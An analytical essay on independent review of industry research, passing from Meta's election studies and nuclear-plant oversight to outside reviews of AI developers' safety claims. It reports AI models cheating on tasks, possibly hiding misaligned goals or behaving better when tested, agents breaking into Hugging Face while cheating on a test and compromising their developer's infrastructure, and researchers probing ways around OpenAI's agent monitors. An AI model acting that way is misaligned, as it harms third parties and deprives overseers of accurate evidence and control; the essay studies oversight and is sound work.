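In *Science* in 2023, Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model. Clegg (2023), Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence". He pointed out that Meta did not pay them and could not restrict their findings. Wagner agreed on both points but objected that Meta controlled the data and limited which questions the academics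 could study.

The first four papers came out in July 2023. Three of them reported experiments that greatly changed volunteers' feeds for three months but had no measurable effect on their political attitudes. Clegg wrote that the results added to evidence that the platforms' key features alone do little to cause harmful polarisation. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* quotes Stroud as saying that this was "not the statement we would make". Experiments lasting three months during a fierce campaign cannot show what years of using Facebook do. The academics had persuaded Meta not to publish Clegg's statement before the papers, but they had no control over what he wrote.

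Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed during one of the experiments, some of them to limit false claims of voter fraud. The experiment's researchers had found 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the usual feed than in a chronological one, but did not report that the usual feed had changed. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent between election day and March 2021.

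If the emergency changes caused that whole drop and affected only the usual feed, they would have covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days, and the gap between the feeds would have been about 32 per cent without them instead of 41. The real figure could be quite different, because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and the public doesn't know when most of the changes applied.

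*We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the researchers stand by their results and say they had warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. In a *Wall Street Journal* article that Slashdot reproduces in *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, Meta said it had been open with the researchers about its actions. *Science* published an editorial about the problem but saw no need for a correction. If Meta did tell the researchers about the changes, lack of access does not explain why the paper left those changes out.

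Even critics of Meta such as Bagchi and colleagues relied on a dataset that the company had shared with academics and, by the time they wrote, had not updated since 2022. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of the social media research in top journals had ties to industry through funding, collaboration or employment. Authors had disclosed only a minority of these ties, and undisclosed ties were also common among the journals' reviewers and editors.

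The project was still producing papers in 2026, according to Stroud's publication list at the University of Texas at Austin (2026). Meta therefore did not shut it down after the first results, but some of the evidence about the 2020 election came out after the 2024 presidential election.

### What differed between the cases

Payment alone doesn't explain these outcomes. The operators fund INPO, yet it twice gave Peach Bottom its lowest rating. Each operator helps pay for reviews of all the others, so INPO depends less on pleasing any one of them than a Gujarati auditor did on pleasing a factory that paid for its own audit. An unhappy operator also could not easily leave if its insurer insisted on seeing the reports. The academics who worked with Meta took no money from the company but relied on it for data, much as outside assessors of AI models rely on developers for access.

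Some insiders were strict, and whether they are may depend on who suffers if they miss something. An engineer on loan to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) judges her own industry, but if she overlooks a dangerous fault, an accident could harm her employer. The cigarette companies were in the opposite position, because the truth about smoking threatened all of them.

The reviewers also differed in what they could do when a company ignored them. INPO could turn to the board, the insurer and a regulator that could close the plant. Meta's academics could contradict Clegg in public. The tobacco board could refuse a grant, but this did not stop the lawyers' projects.

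These three cases were chosen because they are famous and well documented, so they cannot show how often such arrangements fail. Lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to hand over their documents, and Pate's letter survives in the NRC's files because Peach Bottom got into serious trouble. A plant that responded to its first private warning would have left far fewer documents. The cases also differ in too many ways to show which rule made the difference. American nuclear plants became more reliable after INPO began its visits, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and the operators gained experience.

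The nuclear case is also the least like a review of research. INPO's teams judge how well people run a plant and can compare an operator's actions with a written procedure, but a panel reviewing research has no written list of the experiments a researcher should have thought of.

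## Outside reviews of AI developers' written safety work

AI developers have started writing down why they think a model is safe enough, which gives outside experts something more definite to check than an institute's description of itself. But people use "external review" to mean four different jobs.

| What the reviewers judge | Example of a question | Who has tried it |
|---|---|---|
| A claim | Is the risk of sabotage by this model very low? | METR on Anthropic's risk reports, and a team of six on a Google DeepMind safety case |
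| A method | Would this experiment reveal the worst use a criminal could make of the model? | Outside assessors of an OpenAI experiment |
| A company's practices | Does the company protect employees who report safety problems? | The Future of Life Institute's expert panel |
| A research programme | Is the company studying the right dangers, and studying them well? | Apparently nobody |

A company can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it may correctly judge that its current model is harmless but still neglect the research it will need before it builds a dangerous one.

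### METR's first review of a risk report

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful actions, such as corrupting the company's safety research, that a model takes on its own and that help cause a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It asked for a review from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains the verdict and how METR reached it.

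Anthropic based its argument on three general claims about Opus 4: that it was unreliable at complex tasks taking more than tens of minutes, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. Anthropic then examined nine ways sabotage might happen and argued that each contributed little risk.

On 20 August 2025, a small METR team received the full report and a copy showing what Anthropic planned to redact. Anthropic also shared a draft critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the internal evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds. METR could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. METR could also ask Apollo Research, another assessor, what it had seen when testing an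 early version of Opus 4.

METR then gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions its judgement would depend on, and asked the company to confirm or reject each one with a short explanation. For example, Anthropic had to state whether any training had quietly reduced a dangerous ability, which would make tests of that ability misleading. It also had to state whether it was withholding anything else that researchers would consider essential. METR could not verify that answer, unlike the buyer in Milgrom's theory. The checklist still makes concealment riskier, because a company that might otherwise have stayed silent has to lie in writing. METR asked Anthropic to let Anthropic employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. The public has not seen the answers.

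After reading them, METR asked for more detail on five subjects:

- how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of the automated monitors that watch its models
- a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model
- how much more computing power had effectively gone into each new model
- whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning
- whether any employee had reported a problem with the risk report or the work behind it

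Anthropic supplied evidence on the first two. It explained its estimates of computing power, but METR could not directly verify them. Anthropic also said that nobody had reported a breach of its safety policy related to sabotage.

METR's question about training pressure led Anthropic to correct a mistake. Models such as Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing that it could cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing it down. In the checklist, Anthropic had described the pressure on the written reasoning as negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and acknowledged that METR's questions had revealed internal miscommunications.

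No reader of the published report could have found this mistake, because the relevant facts were inside the company. Anthropic's own reviewers had also read the report, but the problem emerged only after an outsider asked for details. METR still depended on Anthropic to investigate honestly and report an unwelcome answer.

METR tried to reduce this dependence by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By publication METR had completed only one interview, in which it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. If one in five of the relevant employees knew that an answer was false and would say so, one interview with a randomly chosen employee would have a 20 per cent chance of uncovering the falsehood, and ten such interviews would have an 89 per cent chance.

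Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions, which were short and covered technical details such as how the company filters its training data. METR thought Anthropic had accurately stated its reasons, commercial sensitivity and the danger of misuse, and had balanced them reasonably against the public's interest in knowing more. It also confirmed that the public version marked every cut. Only two redacted items mattered to METR's conclusions: the estimate of the computing power behind Opus 4 and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that METR had seen this information, though readers still could not check it themselves.

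METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication, but it made no changes. According to METR, the two had an informal understanding that the review was meant to prevent leaks of confidential information rather than to approve METR's conclusions.

### Why METR agreed despite its objections

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues with Anthropic's report, and the final version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR calls an issue "significant" if it creates real uncertainty about a claim without threatening the report's main conclusion. Some of the 12 issues in the final version are new, so more than 11 of the original 23 were removed. METR says Anthropic's revisions dealt with many of them. But METR published only the final version, so readers cannot tell which issues Anthropic fixed and which METR decided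 not to pursue.

The most important of the three significant issues was that Opus 4 might hide bad aims without reasoning about them in words. Training could have made this a habit that needed no planning. The model might also recognise when Anthropic was testing it and behave better, again without writing anything down. METR also complained that Anthropic had not explained how hard it would be to sabotage its safety research or poison the training data of future models.

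METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was low, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4 was not very capable. METR's objections mostly weakened the evidence about the model's motives, but successful sabotage also takes ability, and a model that often makes mistakes on longer tasks would struggle to carry out a complicated plot whatever its motives. This reasoning will soon stop working because each new model is better at long tasks, and developers will then need much stronger evidence about their models' motives.

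### The right conclusion from weak evidence

METR received Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, on 11 February 2026. METR asked more than two dozen questions and sent a draft review within two weeks. Anthropic then revised its report, and METR published a separate review of each version. METR (2026) recommends reading the review of the original version.

Publishing both versions lets readers see that the revisions removed two significant and six minor issues. For example, Anthropic originally argued that dangerous goals would mainly come from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model gets rewards for success. METR objected that such goals could also arise at other stages. In its review of the revised report, METR dropped this objection and moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the relevant claim.

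But METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was more critical than the pilot review. In 2025 METR had agreed or mostly agreed with every major claim. Now it was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals (goals its developer did not intend) from Anthropic's tests. The model might recognise artificial test scenarios, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this would affect the model's behaviour. METR had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating on its tasks in 19 runs, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. Anthropic's tests had missed some bad behaviour of this relatively mild kind, so METR thought they might also have missed something worse.

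Private correspondence with Anthropic resolved some of METR's objections but also gave it new reasons for doubt. One of Anthropic's tests measured whether a model could complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that the experiments using this test had flaws and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at the task than Anthropic had reported. This slightly reduced METR's concern about the model, but METR became slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained mistakes.

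METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) examined this evidence more closely. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. The model was too good for most of the company's tests, so the argument depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

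Five of the 16 people initially answered that this was likely or already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered no, and METR criticised Anthropic for counting the missing response as a no. METR itself had written in March that all five had changed their minds. An outside reviewer can easily repeat a developer's mistake if it sees only a summary of the data.

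The other 15 answers were also less reassuring than they sounded. The lowest option on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 40 per cent would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero. Employees also read in the survey that the company would use it to decide whether the model had crossed a danger threshold, and one table covered capabilities "we don't expect to see". They could probably guess which answer would be convenient, like the forensic experts who knew which side had hired them.

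METR also thought Anthropic had asked too narrow a question, because AI could greatly speed up research without replacing researchers entirely. If models did all the programming and ran all the experiments while people chose the overall direction, AI development could still become dangerously fast.

METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if the original report had been its only evidence. It agreed that the risk was very low because its own tests supported that conclusion and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. This public use is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but it came too late to inform the decision to release the model, and there would be no such evidence for a model that Anthropic used only internally.

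Anthropic could veto publication of both these reviews, though METR said it wanted to limit this power to redactions in future. Without some safeguard, a veto could mislead readers, since they would see only the reviews the company allowed. However, Anthropic let METR say publicly that each review was under way, so if one had not appeared, people would have had good reason to suspect that it was unfavourable.

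### Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic published a much broader risk report in August 2026. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the 186-page report raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but with less confidence, because Anthropic's best tests had become too easy for its models. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees appoint some of the company's directors, had the power to request an external review but had not used it.

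METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's Risk Report, with very different levels of access. For the misalignment section, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. They called their review "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but did neither. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote that the reviewers criticised the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

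The other review was part of a much deeper investigation of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought these models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

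According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. METR also said the public report understated the acceleration. METR had warned in May that AI could speed up research without fully automating it, and by November it was measuring such a speed-up.

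The figure is uncertain. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it seems unlikely that their expectations biased the result towards one. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the official review, saying that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

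Redactions mattered much more this time. In 2025 METR could tell readers that they were missing very little. In November 2026, METR said, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that the redactions included some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded to critics that this made METR's work harder to check. KSL reports that he argued that details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement about some of the evidence it found most important. If METR's staff share a blind spot, other experts have little chance of noticing it.

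### A safety case reviewed from outside

Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, so outsiders could read and criticise it without the company's permission. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, used it to test how outsiders should review such documents. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in total. Some had experience in safety engineering, which the aviation and nuclear industries use to show that a system is safe, and others were new to safety cases.

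DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. According to DeepMind, a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and also had situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and how people are using and watching it. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both abilities.

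Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down concerns. The group then mapped the argument, looked for gaps in its logic and worked out for itself how a model inside Google might cause harm. It also wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case is inadequate. The reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it. Reading alone first was sensible, given how strongly members of the mock grant panels moved toward one another's opinions once they started talking.

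Many of the reviewers' objections concerned basic definitions. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. DeepMind had also limited the case to "internal deployment" without explaining who would use the model and for what. Use by a few researchers running experiments would pose a very different risk from use by about 185,000 Google employees, some of whom maintain Search, Gmail and Android.

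The reviewers then argued that severe harm doesn't require exceptional stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got past ordinary checks without anyone having to hide it.

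These examples weaken DeepMind's argument but do not refute it. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, and both cases were accidents. A model that caused such damage on purpose would also have to find an opportunity and avoid arousing suspicion beforehand. But if an accidental fault can pass the checks, a deliberate one disguised as an accident might too, and designing it may not require stealth at the level of top humans.

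Barrett and colleagues also examined the tests, asking how much more likely each result would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's particular tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They reached similar conclusions about situational awareness. One reason was that DeepMind had not ruled out that the model did badly on purpose. Another was that the tests did not show what the model might do with other tools or with information accumulated over time.

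Even a sound safety case would not stay valid for long, because situational awareness makes a model more useful and so gives developers a commercial reason to increase it. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to specify what behaviour would invalidate its argument. They also wanted evidence about the organisation, such as how it develops models and supervises their use, because industries like aviation do not rely on product tests alone.

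The reviewers had limited contact with DeepMind. Mary Phuong, the safety case's lead author, clarified its main claim before the project began, and the company had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The main text of the review does not include a reply from DeepMind. Because contact was limited, the reviewers spent time reconstructing information that DeepMind may already have had. They write that with regular contact, they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material before going further.

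The reviewers judged DeepMind's safety case by the standards they would apply to a decision to deploy a model, but they acknowledged that it may have been only a research exercise, never used to decide anything. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument so openly and described the gaps as typical of the field. Cotra (2026) made a broader version of this point in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims specific enough for anyone to verify.

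METR's verdicts sound much more favorable than Barrett and colleagues', but the two groups were partly answering different questions. METR asked whether Anthropic's conclusion was true, using any evidence it had, including its own tests. Barrett and colleagues asked whether DeepMind's document proved its conclusion. In May 2026 METR answered both questions about a single report and found that the conclusion was right but the evidence was inadequate.

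### OpenAI's worst-case experiment

In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone could download and modify. OpenAI would not be able to recall downloaded copies or stop people from retraining them for harmful purposes, so before the release it retrained the models itself to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them in areas such as biology and hacking.

Few outside organisations had the equipment or expertise to repeat this experiment. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company asked outside assessors to review its method instead. Over several weeks, OpenAI shared details of the retraining and examples of the models' outputs, and collected structured recommendations.

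In the model card published with the models, OpenAI reported that it had received 22 recommendations and acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. It changed some of the training and tests and clarified its assumptions about attackers with few resources. OpenAI says it gave reasons for the recommendations it did not adopt. Like a Dutch board's position document, such an account helps readers see whether the review had any effect. The count alone is less informative, because a company could accept many easy recommendations and reject the one that might have delayed a release.

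A method review can reveal a missing test or an unrealistic assumption, but it is less likely to reveal a programming error, which the assessors might have found by rerunning the experiment. OpenAI described their task as "confirmation of the claims", but the assessors could confirm only that the method was sensible and that the reported results seemed to support the conclusion.

### Grading whole companies

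The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of outside experts gives developers letter grades on areas such as risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling much more powerful systems. The institute's staff collect public documents for the panel and survey the companies about practices that are not public, such as whistleblowing policies. In the two editions published in 2025, no company received an overall grade above C+.

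Such an index can compare companies that would never invite METR in. Poor grades can also embarrass a company, much as INPO embarrassed the operators of poorly run plants. But the panel knows much less about each company than METR knew about Anthropic, because the survey is a short self-assessment and the experts cannot interview staff to check it. A company may truthfully report that it has a whistleblowing policy even if its employees are afraid to use it. Some companies have not answered the survey, and the experts have to decide how suspicious to be.

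The institute also chooses the experts, and it has campaigned for a pause in the development of the most powerful models. Any bias its panel members share probably makes them too harsh, whereas a panel chosen by the developers would probably be too lenient. A shared bias matters less for comparisons between companies, unless the experts also favour some companies over others.

### Nobody has reviewed a whole research programme

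No expert panel seems to have reviewed an AI developer's safety research the way Dutch panels review research institutes. Such a panel would ask how the company chooses which dangers to study and whether its researchers have enough computing power and time. It would read failed and unpublished studies as well as successful ones. It would also ask safety researchers, without their managers present, whether their results ever change what the company does.

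The existing reviews cover small parts of AI developers' safety work. METR interviewed staff and studied internal data for its November review, but it was investigating how fast AI was accelerating research. Barrett and colleagues wanted evidence about DeepMind as an organisation but had no access to the company. When METR reviewed the sabotage reports, Anthropic had already decided which risks they would cover. A company could publish an excellent report on sabotage while nobody there was studying some other serious danger, and a review of that report might not mention the gap.

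In October 2025 METR warned that Opus 4 might recognise Anthropic's tests, and recommended experiments to find out how well models can tell a test from real use. In March 2026 it raised the same problem with Opus 4.6 and again recommended more research. A panel reviewing Anthropic's whole programme could ask how many people the company assigned to the problem between the two reviews, what they tried, and whether the company released a new model before they had an answer.

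## On-site reviews of AI developers and the terms they accept

An assessor who works on site at a developer can search for evidence instead of waiting for the developer to supply it. In 2025 METR uncovered a mistake in Anthropic's sabotage report by asking questions from outside, but Anthropic had to look up the answers. METR might have found the relevant records itself if it had been on site. The developer still chooses which records an assessor can open, and the two sides agree in advance on what the assessor may say about them.

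### OpenAI's contracts in 2025

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with organisations that test its models before release. Under one excerpt, assessors could use their results for non-commercial research and academic publication if they revealed no confidential information without written permission and got OpenAI's written approval before publishing or disclosing anything.

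The contracts' broad definition of confidential information covered whatever the assessor learned about OpenAI's technology, business or finances, as well as the terms of the contract and the assessor's own work product. Results from an unreleased model were confidential until its release. So an assessor would have needed OpenAI's permission to tell anyone that a model used only inside the company hid its mistakes. A milder excerpt lifted most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets, and let researchers publish non-commercial work based on the public version of a model.

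OpenAI says it checks drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and points to reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular that were released after such checks. But the published clauses of its contracts do not limit its reasons for refusing publication. Checking accuracy is reasonable, since an outsider can easily misunderstand an unfamiliar system. A Dutch institute under review can also correct factual errors in a panel's draft but, unlike OpenAI, it cannot stop the board from publishing the report.

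By default, assessors received models that OpenAI intended to release. When a test required more access, OpenAI sometimes provided versions that answer even harmful requests, or let assessors read a model's raw reasoning. Assessors could learn a good deal under these contracts, but the public could hear about it only if OpenAI approved.

### One report on four developers

METR negotiated better publication terms for a pilot in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It published the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May 2026. METR assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could have started a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

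Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast their models were improving. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which non-public facts METR could reveal. The companies saw a draft of METR's public report a week before publication and could suggest corrections, but they had no right to approve it.

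However, any company could leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it had approved some of its non-public information for the report. It could therefore read METR's private assessment first and withdraw if it disliked the result. Suppose five companies join such a pilot, each has a one-in-five chance of a damning private report, and every company that gets one leaves. On average, the public would read about four companies, none of which had a damning report, and would not know about the fifth. In Dye's model, readers at least know that the silent manager exists. Nothing suggests that a company left METR's pilot, but the pilot's rules would have kept such an exit secret. By contrast, METR had been free to announce its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report while the review was under way.

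The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned these changes only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it calls subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without notice.

METR admits that its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced the pilot. This was one reason it offered the silent exit and did not object to more redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR nevertheless stands by its conclusions.

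Leaving out poorly supported criticism is often good practice. It biases the report only if the assessor is less strict about poorly supported praise, and readers cannot tell whether that happened. Avoiding comparisons may have hurt readers more, because any leniency METR showed equally to all four companies would not have affected a ranking. But a company that expects to come last has little reason to volunteer, and METR would have had nothing to report without volunteers.

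### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the attack involved about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI took at least a week after the agents' first problematic behaviour to discover that its models were responsible.

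OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work on OpenAI's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety. They took no payment from OpenAI. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice because the first dataset had limitations.

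OpenAI limited the investigation to the attack and the run-up to it. The outside researchers mostly studied 7 to 13 July for their 91-page report, although Redwood's page for it gives a start date of 26 June. Wijk and colleagues did not examine earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's response, or its plans to prevent another attack. OpenAI covered the events before and after the attack in its own 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

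Those limits made it harder to explain why the agents had behaved as they did. On 28 July METR had published advice on investigating such incidents, which includes interviewing employees and studying whether training encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An investigator who reads only what the agents wrote during an attack may learn how they planned it, but not why training produced agents willing to do it.

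The researchers also had far more material than they could read. Spending one minute on each of the 17,600 actions would have taken about 293 hours, but three people working eight hours a day for six days have only 144 hours between them. They therefore relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, though they acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt as saying the agents' analyses were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

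A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that the researchers had read the records using the same model responsible for some of the misbehaviour. The commenter argued that the method would fail completely if that model were secretly protecting other copies of itself. Even an honest model may treat its copies' behaviour as normal, and adding more copies as readers would not remove this shared bias. A model from another developer might help if it has different blind spots.

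People can also check by hand a random sample of the records that the AI labelled harmless. If they read 300 and find no problems, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the AI missed problems in no more than 1 per cent of such records. But 1 per cent of hundreds of thousands of records could still be thousands, and a single message may be enough to reveal a plan.

The publication terms were reasonably good. OpenAI could redact the report, but the researchers told readers that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so. Readers therefore knew that the report's main weaknesses were its narrow scope and the lack of time.

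### Three weeks testing OpenAI's monitors

METR and Redwood accepted stricter publication terms for another project at OpenAI that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to look for ways around the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. According to Reuters, the two researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site.

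METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in the system. They gave OpenAI a full 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, which came out on 22 October, about ten weeks after the project ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and unlike in some earlier reviews, METR and Redwood could not independently tell readers about the redactions. They said they expected more openness in future. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

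There was good reason to keep some details private, since a precise description of a weakness could help an attacker or an agent exploit it. But OpenAI could have let the researchers say how much it had removed, and on what subjects, without revealing how to defeat the monitors. There was also little standardisation. The rules about disclosing redactions differed from those for the Hugging Face report, although the same three organisations had agreed to both within a few weeks.

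Developers also worry that assessors' staff could take valuable information to rivals, according to Reuters, or that criminals could steal it from the assessors. METR reported on 31 August that it had suffered two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models. METR believed they had not reached any sensitive information, but a developer could reasonably ask for strict controls before giving a small non-profit access to its code. The developer can use escorts and company laptops to reduce the risk of theft without controlling what the assessor concludes.

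### A promise and three dismissals

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI developers. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same and give the evaluators "employee-like access". This would have been a much bigger change than another short project, because employees can usually follow a problem across teams and ask colleagues about things nobody has written down.

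Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three researchers who had worked closely with outside safety organisations or publicly raised concerns about AI. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes all three researchers' posts about the firings. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that the company said it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said talking to METR had been his job, and he believed the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

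Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, wrote that OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three researchers said in an open letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, warned that remaining employees would fear dismissal for raising concerns or working closely with outsiders.

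OpenAI gave a different account in a statement on 9 October, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces. It said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described in their letter. The company denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns, but would not give details because it generally keeps employment matters private. It said it was still committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

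Both accounts are hard to verify because employers often have good reasons not to discuss a dismissal, and dismissed employees may not know, or may not want to reveal, everything the employer found. The researchers' claim that OpenAI used a pretext is plausible given their work, but it is also plausible that people in regular contact with outsiders shared something they should not have. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, while people at OpenAI did not comment.

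Whichever account is true, assessors may now find OpenAI's staff less willing to talk. In the earlier example of METR's interviews at Anthropic, ten interviews had an 89 per cent chance of exposing a false answer. If fear cut the share of employees who would speak up from one in five to one in 20, the same ten interviews would have a 40 per cent chance. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell an assessor, and it could do so without discussing the three researchers.

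### METR's proposal and Anthropic's terms

On 14 October METR described the access it wanted in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It proposed three kinds of assessment:

- an alignment assessment, which would analyse a developer's internal incidents and ask whether training might be hiding evidence of worse problems
- a control assessment, which would ask whether internal agents could cause serious harm without getting caught
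- an assessment of how much AI is speeding up the developer's research

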